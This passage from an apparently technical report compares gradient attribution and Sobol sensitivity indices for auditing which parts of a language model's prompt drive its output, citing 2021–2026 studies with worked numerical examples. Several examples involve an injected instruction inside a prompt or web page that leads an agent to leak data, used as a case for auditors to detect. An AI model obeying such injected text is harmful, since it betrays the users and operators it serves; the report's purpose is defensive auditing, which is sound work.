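The guarantee concerns the worst case, and real training might not produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on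 images.

Despite the theorem, integrated gradients correctly measure the total change from baseline to input, which is 1 for both models in the example. The mistake is to read that total as a prediction about a small change at the input. The plain gradient is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes but can fail for larger ones, as it did with the sigmoid. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs with only a few possible values, such as a prompt part that is either present or absent. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient scores predict the effect of including or removing that part.

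*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a further limit. When features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions where scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features nearly duplicate others. Both results are reasons not to score two statements of the same rule in a prompt separately.

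Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. After *n* runs on randomly chosen changes, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least 1 − 0.6*ⁿ*, so five runs give at least 92%. For ten features that may act together, the same confidence takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

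## Gradients applied to language-model prompts

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't change by a small amount, so auditors compute gradient attribution for text using the tokens' embeddings, which can change by any amount. In practice, though, an auditor wants to know what would happen if the operator reworded a rule or deleted an email. In tests from 2025 and 2026, gradient scores often identified important tokens better than chance, but they were a poor measure of how much a whole part of a long prompt mattered.

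### From a change of wording to a bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked why models respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. They treat the model as a continuous function. Its input is *h*, the numbers that encode the prompt, and its output is log π(*y* | *h*), the logarithm of the probability of a chosen next token *y*, such as the letter of the correct answer. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ encode two wordings, and let Δ*h* = *h*₁ − *h*₀. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

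log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) = *g* · Δ*h* + remainder.

Here *g* is the gradient at *h*₀, and the dot product *g* · Δ*h* multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The remainder shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the wordings, so Liu and Chu drop it. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and therefore

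| *g* · Δ*h* | ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

If *g* = (3, −1) and Δ*h* = (0.2, 0.4), the first-order estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the bound is 3.16 × 0.45, or about 1.4. The bound is much larger because it ignores direction. It equals what the first-order estimate would be if the new wording moved the encoding the same distance exactly along the gradient. The bound also leaves out the remainder, so it limits only the first-order estimate, and the actual difference can exceed it.

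The embeddings pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, the *hidden state*, for every token. The expansion can start from any layer. Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance at each layer in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections (ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) into 12 templates, which are different wordings of the text around a question. They also used Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions.

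In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC Challenge, the gradient was larger in early layers than in later ones, while the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of the gradient and the distance tended to rise through the layers in all the models. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

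The comparison with the classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and it can grow just because the vectors get longer. A large bound also allows a large difference without guaranteeing one. When Liu and Chu changed the target from an answer letter to a digit between 0 and 9, the bound rose, but the actual difference in log probability between wordings became much smaller.

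The bound worked better for comparing related models. PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity, is the fraction of template pairs for which the model answers a question correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other, averaged over questions. Liu and Chu found that, within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore. Each family has only two or three models, so the correlation is suggestive at most.

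They also ran the model on one wording, overwrote its hidden state at one layer with the state from another wording, and let the run continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the overwrite, about a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 with the overwrite a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The hidden states evidently carry the effect of the wording. But copying more of one run into another should bring their outputs closer whether or not the first-order expansion is accurate, so the experiment doesn't test the expansion.

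### Template against question

In a separate analysis without gradients, Liu and Chu compared how much the template and the question influenced the next token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They fitted a linear regression with template and question as the two factors, then divided each factor's sum of squares by the total. The resulting share of variance, called *eta squared*, is a global measurement. The template explained more variance than the question did in every model except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

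The templates differ in how they end as well as in style, which makes this result less surprising. Four of the twelve end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a likely next token. Several others stop right after the last option, where the model might well start a new line first. Switching between these endings could raise or lower the logits of A, B, C and D together without changing which is highest. In this analysis, templates move the logits more than questions do, but they may have much less effect on which answer the model chooses.

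### When a slope can describe a jump

Rewording a rule changes its encoding by a finite amount, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes from the original encoding. The first-order estimate is good if the gradient stays nearly constant between the two encodings, which is more likely when they are close together. Wordings with similar meanings don't necessarily have close encodings. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did. They attribute this to tokenization, because a misspelled word splits into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Reordering the tokens also moved the state further than shifting a few of them slightly.

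Deletion is harder still to describe with a gradient, because it isn't obvious which direction in the embedding space leads to "absent". Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, solve this by giving each part a deletion weight *w* between 0 and 1. The weight acts on attention, the operation through which a model draws on other tokens. At *w* = 0 the part is fully available, and at *w* = 1 the result is exactly that of deleting it while the other tokens keep their positions. The effect of deleting one part is then a sum of Taylor terms,

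φ(deleted) − φ(full prompt) = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + …,

where φ is the log probability of the original output. The gradient supplies only *a*₁.

In an invented case where *a*₁ = −0.5, *a*₂ = −1.5, *a*₃ = −2 and there are no further terms, deleting the part lowers the log probability by 4, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5. This could happen if the model can still use a half-suppressed instruction, so that the output changes only near full deletion. The same kind of saturation caused errors in the image maps.

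Liaw and colleagues call a model *stable* if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer to the question. They first took that item out of the expansion and measured the exact effect of deleting it. For the 11 irrelevant items that remained, the estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders. They present this small experiment as a proof of concept.

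Their way of choosing that item is useful in itself. They ranked the items by gradient size and ran the exact deletion on the top one, which contained the answer. The gradient only had to produce a shortlist, so an error in its size would not have mattered as long as the right item came first.

### From token scores to prompt parts

A gradient gives a vector for every token, but an auditor wants one number for a system rule or an email. This requires a way to turn each vector into a token score and a way to combine the scores. Sequence Salience, a Google tool that Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, offers two token scores. One is the gradient's length, or L2 norm, which is never negative. The other is gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which can be positive or negative. The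 tool then adds up the token scores in each word, sentence, paragraph or other segment that the user defines.

The two sums answer different questions. To first order, replacing every embedding in a part with zeros changes the output by

−( *g*₁ · *h*₁ + *g*₂ · *h*₂ + … ),

where *gᵢ* and *hᵢ* are the gradient and embedding of token *i*. The sum of dot products is therefore an estimate of what the part contributes compared with an all-zero encoding. The sum of norms instead measures exposure to small edits. If each embedding can move a short distance *r* in any direction, the first-order change in the output is at most *r* times that sum. Every extra token adds to it, so longer parts tend to score higher.

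An invented prompt shows how far the rankings can diverge:

| Prompt part | Tokens | Sum of norms | Average norm | Sum of dot products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System rule | 40 | 0.80 | 0.02 | +0.05 |
| User request | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.30 |
| Injected instruction | 8 | 0.48 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

The system rule ranks first by summed norm, the injected instruction by average norm, and the user request by summed dot product. The rule's dot products nearly cancel because some of its tokens raise the output's score and others lower it. The injected instruction's summed dot product is negative, so to first order, zeroing the instruction would make the output more likely, which the norms alone don't show.

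Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than they are. They report that this wasn't a major problem in informal use, since punctuation and other short segments scored low and the important segments were still easy to spot. Their example prompts were fairly short. The risk is greater for an agent whose prompt contains a 20-token rule and a web page of several thousand tokens.

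Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial for the tool, shows how a developer might use such a map. A prompt asks Gemma, a small open model, to recommend dishes, and includes a few worked examples. For a user who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, the model recommends quiche Lorraine, which contains eggs. The sentence-level map for this recommendation is darkest on the task instruction at the top, followed by the "Analysis" lines of the worked examples, especially the one about onion soup. The line after that one mistakenly recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions. When the developer corrects this line, the model answers correctly.

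The map highlighted text near the mistake, but a person had to read the prompt to notice it. Correcting the mistake changed the model's answer but left the map largely the same. The evidence that the faulty line mattered came from editing it and running the model again. Tenney and colleagues similarly describe the scores as heuristics that mostly do not predict behavior causally.

### Influence through generated text

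Gradients can also miss a prompt's indirect effects when the output is long. Suppose an agent reads a system rule, writes a plan, and then acts on the plan. The plan becomes part of the model's input, and the action may depend almost entirely on it. If the auditor computes a gradient for the action with the plan held fixed, the rule can score close to zero even though the plan would have been different without it. Deletion can miss the same effect if the auditor removes the rule but leaves the plan in place.

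Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence back through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method that can score the input of a single generation step. It scores everything that came before each generated token, including earlier generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The results form a table *A* of direct influence, and the total influence is

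*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The term *A*² covers influence that passes through one intermediate piece of text, *A*³ through two, and so on. The series ends because text can only depend on what came before it.

For example, suppose 0.9 of the direct influence on a plan comes from a system rule and 0.1 from an email. Of the direct influence on the action that follows, 0.1 comes from the rule, 0.3 from the email and 0.6 from the plan. By direct influence alone, the email matters three times as much as the rule. Dividing the plan's 0.6 between the rule and the email in proportion to their influence on the plan gives the rule 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the email 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

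Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, with five underlying attribution methods. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and used attribution to explain the model's final sentence. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50% of an equal split among the relevant sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average.

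The average gain varied widely between methods. For integrated gradients, it works out at about 4%, and coverage fell slightly in two of the four models. For a method that replaces whole sentences and measures the drop in the output's probability, the average gain was about 90%. The measure favors an even spread of attribution, which may not match how much the model depended on each sentence.

Walker and Ewetz therefore also removed prompt sentences one by one, from highest score to lowest, and tracked how quickly the output's probability fell. CAGE did better than the direct scores in every comparison. The improvement averaged 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other tasks, which required the model to combine facts from a long text and to repeat facts from a list.

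Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, an audit that uses it can't distinguish parts of a prompt that worked against the output from parts that had no effect. If an agent leaks data despite a rule against it, for example, the rule should have a negative score, but CAGE would give it zero. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but multiplying them along the paths flipped signs and made values grow uncontrollably, and the results got worse.

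### Gradient scores against deletion

The same experiments directly compare gradients with deletion, done here by replacing one sentence at a time. Walker and Ewetz report the area under the falling probability curve, which is lower when a method ranks the influential sentences earlier. On the long-text questions with Llama 3 8B, before CAGE was applied, integrated gradients scored 0.474 and single-sentence replacement scored 0.341. Across four models and three tasks, sentence replacement did better in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were on Llama 3 3B. The test somewhat favors sentence replacement, because the method's scores and the test both come from replacing sentences in the same way.

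Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used randomly chosen tokens as the baseline instead. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how well the model's original prediction was preserved. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets it beat. They tested gradient and attention scores on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks, for a total of 56 settings.

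In 18 of the 56 settings, the win rate was below 50%, so the chosen tokens did worse than random ones. Gradient scores account for 14 of these, half of all the gradient settings. Some win rates were just below 50%, but others were far lower. GPT-2's gradients, for example, had a win rate of 29.5% on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In many of the bad cases, the highest gradient scores went to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", rather than to words like "gorgeous" that carried the sentiment of a film review.

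Gradients can also do very well. On the same e-SNLI task, the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the study. The win rate was 90.1% when the other tokens were replaced with words from elsewhere in the dataset instead of deleted. Success on one model and task therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, much as with the image maps.

A test can distort the comparison between attribution methods if it leaves more text in place for some than for others. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that randomly blanks out embeddings and keeps high-scoring tokens more often. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 tokens with random scores and about 20 with gradient methods. The random scores did better, 0.13 to 0.09, because more of the review was left.

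Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected amount of text, and repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. With this adjustment, gradient methods beat random scores at identifying text that was enough to preserve the output, scoring about 0.50 against 0.43 on one model and 0.46 against 0.37 on the other. At identifying text whose removal changed the output, they beat random scores on one model but were level with them on the other, at 0.49 to 0.52 against 0.50. Most methods had an advantage only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. An auditor looking for the few decisive words in a prompt needs a method that works when the test keeps or removes only a small part of it.

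Long prompts look worse still at first sight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They then calculated what share of the total attribution fell on the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question. For Mistral-7B and the norm of the gradient, the shares were:

| Prompt length in tokens | Share if all tokens score equally | Share with gradient norm | Ratio |
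|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.20% | 10.22% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 2.40% | 3.23% | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.44% | 2.41% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.72% | 1.17% | 1.6 |

The fall from 10.22% to 1.17%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in accuracy, may instead reflect the growing number of irrelevant tokens, whose small scores add up. The last column, which divides their gradient result by the equal-score result, shows that relevant tokens scored roughly one and a half times the average at every length. The test also assumes that the filler has no influence and that the system prompt has some, without checking either by deletion.

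A second experiment, which did delete tokens, supports the view that the gradient norm ranks tokens better than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about the remaining text. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% using gradient-norm scores and 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores. With 90% removed, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%. Other methods did better at 90% removal, including one that Zhang and colleagues propose, which reached 65.1%.

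So a gradient can rank useful tokens near the top and still give a badly misleading total for a part of the prompt. When a long web page contains a short injected instruction, the page's harmless text can receive most of the attribution because there is so much more of it. Comparing the highest-scoring tokens of each part avoids this but brings back the problem of meaningless function words ranking highest.

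### Cost and access

Gradients remain attractive because they take little compute. For one target, such as the first token of a tool call, a single forward pass and a single backward pass score every token in the input. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each part, plus the original run. If the parts are 10,000 individual tokens, that means 10,001 runs, which can be infeasible. If the prompt is divided into ten parts, it takes only 11 runs, and most auditors can measure the effect of each deletion directly.

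More elaborate gradient methods save less computation. Walker and Ewetz used 20 steps for integrated gradients, so each target takes about 20 forward and backward passes. CAGE also needs scores for every generated token or sentence in the chain. Liaw and colleagues prove that, for a stable model, the number of evaluations needed to estimate the effects of all single deletions to a fixed accuracy does not depend on the number of tokens. They note that running every deletion may have been faster for their own 12 items.

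The backward pass that computes gradients requires access to the model's weights and internal calculations. Anyone running an open model such as Llama, Mistral or Gemma has this access. A customer using a closed model through a company's API sees only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so they have to audit the prompt by changing it and comparing outputs.

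## Sobol indices: dividing the variation in output among the inputs

An auditor can calculate Sobol indices without seeing inside a model, using only chosen prompts and the model's outputs. The auditor varies all the prompt parts together and turns each output into a number, such as 1 if an agent sent a file and 0 if it didn't. The indices measure how much of the variance in that number each part accounts for, alone and in combination with other parts. The first-order and total indices in the earlier three-part example were Sobol indices, and they were easy to calculate exactly because there were only eight possible prompts. With more inputs, analysts usually estimate the indices from a sample, and the size of that sample determines whether the method is practical.

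### Splitting an output into effects

Suppose an assistant's replies are 2 sentences long by default. They are 4 sentences long if the system prompt has a rule about giving examples, 6 if the user asks for detail, and 12 if both are present. The rule and the request each appear independently in half of the prompts, so the average reply is 6 sentences long.

The assistant writes an average of 8 sentences with the rule and 4 without it. The overall average is 6, so the rule's main effect is +2 when it is present and −2 when it is absent. The request's main effect is likewise +3 or −3. For a prompt with both, adding the main effects to the overall average gives 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 sentences, but the assistant writes 12. The difference is the interaction, which is +1 when both parts or neither are present and −1 when only one is.

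The same split works for any number of inputs. For three it is

*Y* = *f*₀ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₁₂ + *f*₁₃ + *f*₂₃ + *f*₁₂₃.

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses this decomposition to study language models. The constant *f*₀ is the average output. The main effect *f*₁ is E[*Y* | *X*₁] − *f*₀, and the interaction *f*₁₂ is E[*Y* | *X*₁, *X*₂] − *f*₀ − *f*₁ − *f*₂. The last term, *f*₁₂₃, is what remains of *Y* after subtracting all the other terms. Every term except the constant averages to zero over each input it depends on.

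If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of *Y*. In the example, the variances are 4 for the rule, 9 for the request and 1 for the interaction, which total 14. Dividing each by 14 gives first-order indices of 0.29 for the rule and 0.64 for the request, and an interaction share of 0.07. Adding the interaction share to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.36 for the rule and 0.71 for the request. For three inputs, *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* gives the first input's total index as *S*₁ + *S*₁₂ + *S*₁₃ + *S*₁₂₃.

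Neither index requires the separate terms. The first-order index is, as before, *Sᵢ* = Var( E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*] ) / Var(*Y*), and the total index is

*Tᵢ* = E[ Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*),

where *X*₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except *Xᵢ*. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) derives them from the law of total variance, Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]. If *X* is a single input, the first term is the variance that knowing this input explains. If *X* is all the other inputs, the second term is the variance that remains when they are known. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) accordingly describes the total index as the fraction of variance that would remain if every other input could be fixed.

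An auditor who wants to rule out a part needs the total index, because a part with a first-order index of zero can still matter through interactions. A total index of zero means the part made no difference anywhere in the range tested. Neither index shows the direction of an effect. In the three-part example, the rule that prevented leaks and the injection that caused them had the same indices. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) adds that the method summarizes uncertainty by variance alone, so it ignores other features of the output's distribution.

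### Two matrices of sampled prompts

Variance-based sensitivity analysis dates from the 1970s, when chemists used it to study uncertain reaction rates. The mathematician Ilya Sobol defined the indices in 1993, and Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli added the total index in 1996. The obvious way to calculate the indices is a double loop that fixes one input, averages over all the others, and repeats this for many values of every input. Michiel Jansen in 1999 and Saltelli in 2002 published estimators that need less computation because they use the same runs for several inputs. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes Saltelli's 2002 estimator and a 2010 version by Saltelli and colleagues as the most widely used.

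For a prompt with *d* parts, the sampling scheme has four steps:

1. Draw *N* prompts at random and write them as the rows of a matrix *A*, with one column for each part. Draw another *N* prompts independently and write them as a matrix *B*.
2. For each part *i*, copy *A* and replace column *i* with the same column of *B*. Call the result *C*⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Run the model on every row of *A*, *B* and the *d* mixed matrices, which takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs.
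4. Compare the outputs row by row.

One row of the reply-length example might look like this:

| Matrix | Rule about examples | Request for detail | Sentences in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | present | absent | 4 |
| *B* | absent | present | 6 |
| *C* for the rule | absent (from *B*) | absent | 2 |
| *C* for the request | present | present (from *B*) | 12 |

Jansen's estimators are

*Tᵢ* ≈ (1/2*N*) Σⱼ ( *f*(*Aⱼ*) − *f*(*Cⱼ*⁽ⁱ⁾) )² / *V*

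*Sᵢ* ≈ 1 − (1/2*N*) Σⱼ ( *f*(*Bⱼ*) − *f*(*Cⱼ*⁽ⁱ⁾) )² / *V*,

where *V* is the variance of the outputs and *j* numbers the rows. They work because the variance of a quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Row *A* and the rule's row *C* differ only in the rule, so their difference reflects the rule's effect with everything else fixed. In this row, half the squared difference is (4 − 2)²/2 = 2. Over all possible rows the average is 5, and 5/14 is the total index of 0.36.

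Row *B* and the rule's row *C* have the same value for the rule and independent draws of everything else. Half the squared difference between their outputs is (6 − 2)²/2 = 8 here and averages 10 over all rows. That average is the variance that remains once the rule is known, so the rule on its own explains 1 − 10/14, or 0.29, of the total variance of 14.

With few rows, the estimates can be far off and even fall below 0 or above 1. Many analysts therefore replace random draws with quasi-random sequences, which cover the range of inputs more evenly.

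### Random masks on pictures and film reviews

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used total indices to explain individual decisions of image and text classifiers. They divided a picture into an 11 × 11 grid and gave each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1. Lower numbers faded a region more toward a uniform baseline color. These numbers were the inputs, and the classifier's score for the chosen label was the output. With *N* = 32, the two-matrix scheme took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per picture, and the 121 total indices formed a heat map.

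This use is global in that the masks vary all the regions over a wide range, but local in that every masked picture comes from the same original. A region's index describes its influence on faded versions of that picture and may not hold for other pictures. Likewise, randomly deleting parts of one agent's prompt would not show how the agent would behave with different rules or emails.

Fel and colleagues mainly compared their method with two others that need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers one region at a time, as leave-one-out does. RISE, from 2018, covers random sets of regions and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. They ran RISE with the recommended 8,000 masks. In the main test of faithfulness, they deleted pixels from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, highest score first, and tracked how fast the classifier's score fell. Lower numbers are better:

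| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |

The total index did better than RISE on all four networks with about half as many runs. Integrated gradients, which need access to the network's internals, did better still on three of them. Interactions seem to have mattered, because maps made from first-order indices scored worse than those made from total indices on every network (0.170 against 0.121 on ResNet50V2). Occlusion did worse than a random ranking, which even a crude method should not do. Its scores may reflect a problem in how the experimenters set it up, so they are weak evidence against single deletions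 in general.

RISE did better on the opposite test, which starts from a uniform picture and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. On ResNet50V2, RISE scored 0.546 and the total index 0.370, where higher is better, and RISE also won on the other three networks. Fel and colleagues consider this test less relevant because the first few pixels added dominate the result, and the pictures at that stage barely resemble the original. But they acknowledge that the first steps also strongly affect the deletion test, so the claim that their method is more faithful than RISE depends on which test one accepts.

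Fel and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object named by the label. With ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC pictures, it did so in 89.6% of cases for the total index, 86.4% for RISE and 90.4% for GradCAM. Always choosing the center of the picture gave 69.6%. This test measures agreement with people, who may not use the same evidence as the network. Randomizing the network's weights layer by layer also changed the maps, so the method passed the sanity check from 2018.

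Good rankings took fewer runs than the full scheme. The deletion score on ResNet50V2 was 0.151 with 492 runs, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with 3,936. After 1,000 runs, a Sobol map had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the map from 10,000 runs, compared with 0.65 for RISE. These correlations compare each method with its own 10,000-run map, so they measure how quickly its ranking stabilizes, not whether the ranking is correct.

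The text experiment is the closest to a prompt audit. Words can't be faded, so Fel and colleagues kept each word if its random number was above 0.5 and deleted it otherwise. They explained the decisions of two film-review classifiers, BERT and a smaller network called an LSTM, on 1,000 texts, then deleted up to 20 words from each text in order of score. On BERT, where lower is again better, the total index scored 0.662 and the gradient methods scored between 0.682 and 0.689. Deleting single words, the text version of occlusion, did best with 0.531.

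Part of the difference arose because total indices have no sign. Words that count against the predicted label also get high indices, but deleting them raises the score. When Fel and colleagues gave each index the sign of the word's effect in a single deletion, the result improved to 0.598. The rest of the difference came from the choice of masks. The masks removed half the words on average, often including those that decided the sentiment, whereas the test began with the complete review. With only about 5% of the words missing, the signed index scored 0.527, level with single deletion. Using a wide range of masks can therefore give a worse explanation of the output for one intact text, so an auditor who wants to explain a particular output should keep most of the prompt in place.

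### Uses on language models

Researchers have since applied the method to units other than prompt parts. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses total indices to rank the concepts a text classifier relies on. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a variant to the components inside two language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each layer of these models has an attention component and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 24 such components.

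They replaced each component's output with its output on a similar prompt and, in a separate test, set it to zero. In both cases, the index was the average squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer, divided by twice the variance of that preference across prompts. This has the same form as Jansen's estimator for the total index. They used 500 pairs of prompts for each task.

The two interventions could give very different results. Given the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th. Across the factual prompts, this MLP's swap index was 2.3 times its zero index. It ranked first among the 24 components under swapping, but between 9th and 13th under three standard importance measures, including setting it to zero. Its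 swap index fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts shared a relation, such as citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared just the subject. This suggests that the MLP mostly carries information about the relation.

The same distinction applies to a system rule, since replacing it with a different rule may have a larger effect than deleting it. A true total index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues also treat an estimate clearly above 1 as a sign that the intervention may have produced states the model would not normally reach. Jansen's formula assumes that the old and new values come from the same distribution. Zeroing a component breaks this assumption, and so does deleting a rule, unless the auditor included "no rule" among the alternatives from the start.

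Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied interactions between the words of a prompt. Their interactions add up to the output itself, whereas Sobol's terms divide up its variance. For a set of words, the interaction is the output with all of them present, minus the outputs with smaller subsets, plus or minus further corrections. For two words it is

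*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

where *v* is the log-odds of the correct answer. Calculating all the interactions among *n* words takes 2ⁿ masked prompts.

Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They called an interaction unstable if switching templates reversed its sign or more than doubled or halved its size. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples had more stable interactions, mainly among small sets of words.

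The instability of large interactions may come partly from the number of outputs they combine. In the basic formula, an interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output shifts by a small random amount, the result shifts by about 32 times as much, because the square root of 1,024 is 32. Sobol's terms are averages over prompts, so these shifts tend to cancel out. An audit based on Sobol's terms should be less sensitive to them, though nobody has shown this for the templates that Qin and colleagues used.

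Few published studies apply Sobol indices to whole prompt parts. *Modular Conversational Agents for Surveys and Interviews* (2024) gives formulas for an interview agent's sensitivity to its system prompt and question prompts, but warns that a complete analysis might be impractical. Several experiments use similar methods without computing the indices. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) gives each position in a prompt a list of alternative texts, runs every combination, and fits a regression to the results. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses two versions of a system-level setting with four manipulative styles in the user's message, such as personal insults and conditional approval. Each style is either present or absent, giving 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026)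 uses an analysis of variance with seven factors, including language, instructions and persona.

Sobol indices are easy to compute from such experiments. When every combination appears equally often, a standard analysis of variance separates the main effects from the interactions, and dividing their variances by the total variance gives the indices. The existing studies are therefore good evidence that an audit of prompt parts is feasible, but they don't show how often the total index would change an auditor's conclusions in a real product.

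### The number of runs

With a base sample of *N* = 1,000, the cost depends heavily on how finely the auditor divides the prompt:

| Unit | Number of parts | Runs with two matrices | All on/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole messages | 3 | 5,000 | 8 |
| Paragraphs | 10 | 12,000 | 1,024 |
| Sentences | 20 | 22,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Tokens | 500 | 502,000 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

When a prompt has only a few parts, each either present or absent, running every combination is better than sampling. Three parts have only eight combinations, and running each once gives the exact indices if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. If it doesn't, each combination needs repeated runs. With one run per combination, this takes fewer runs than the two-matrix scheme with *N* = 1,000 for up to 13 parts. It also lets the auditor change the input distribution afterwards. If injected instructions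 are rarer than assumed, the auditor can reweight the same eight outputs without running the model again.

The right *N* depends on the purpose. Fel and colleagues needed only a ranking, for which 32 was enough. Miao and Matveev wanted accurate indices for their diabetes network, and found that the confidence intervals narrowed only gradually as they increased the sample from 128 to 65,536 points. They concluded that even this small network needs many points to separate the indices of similar inputs.

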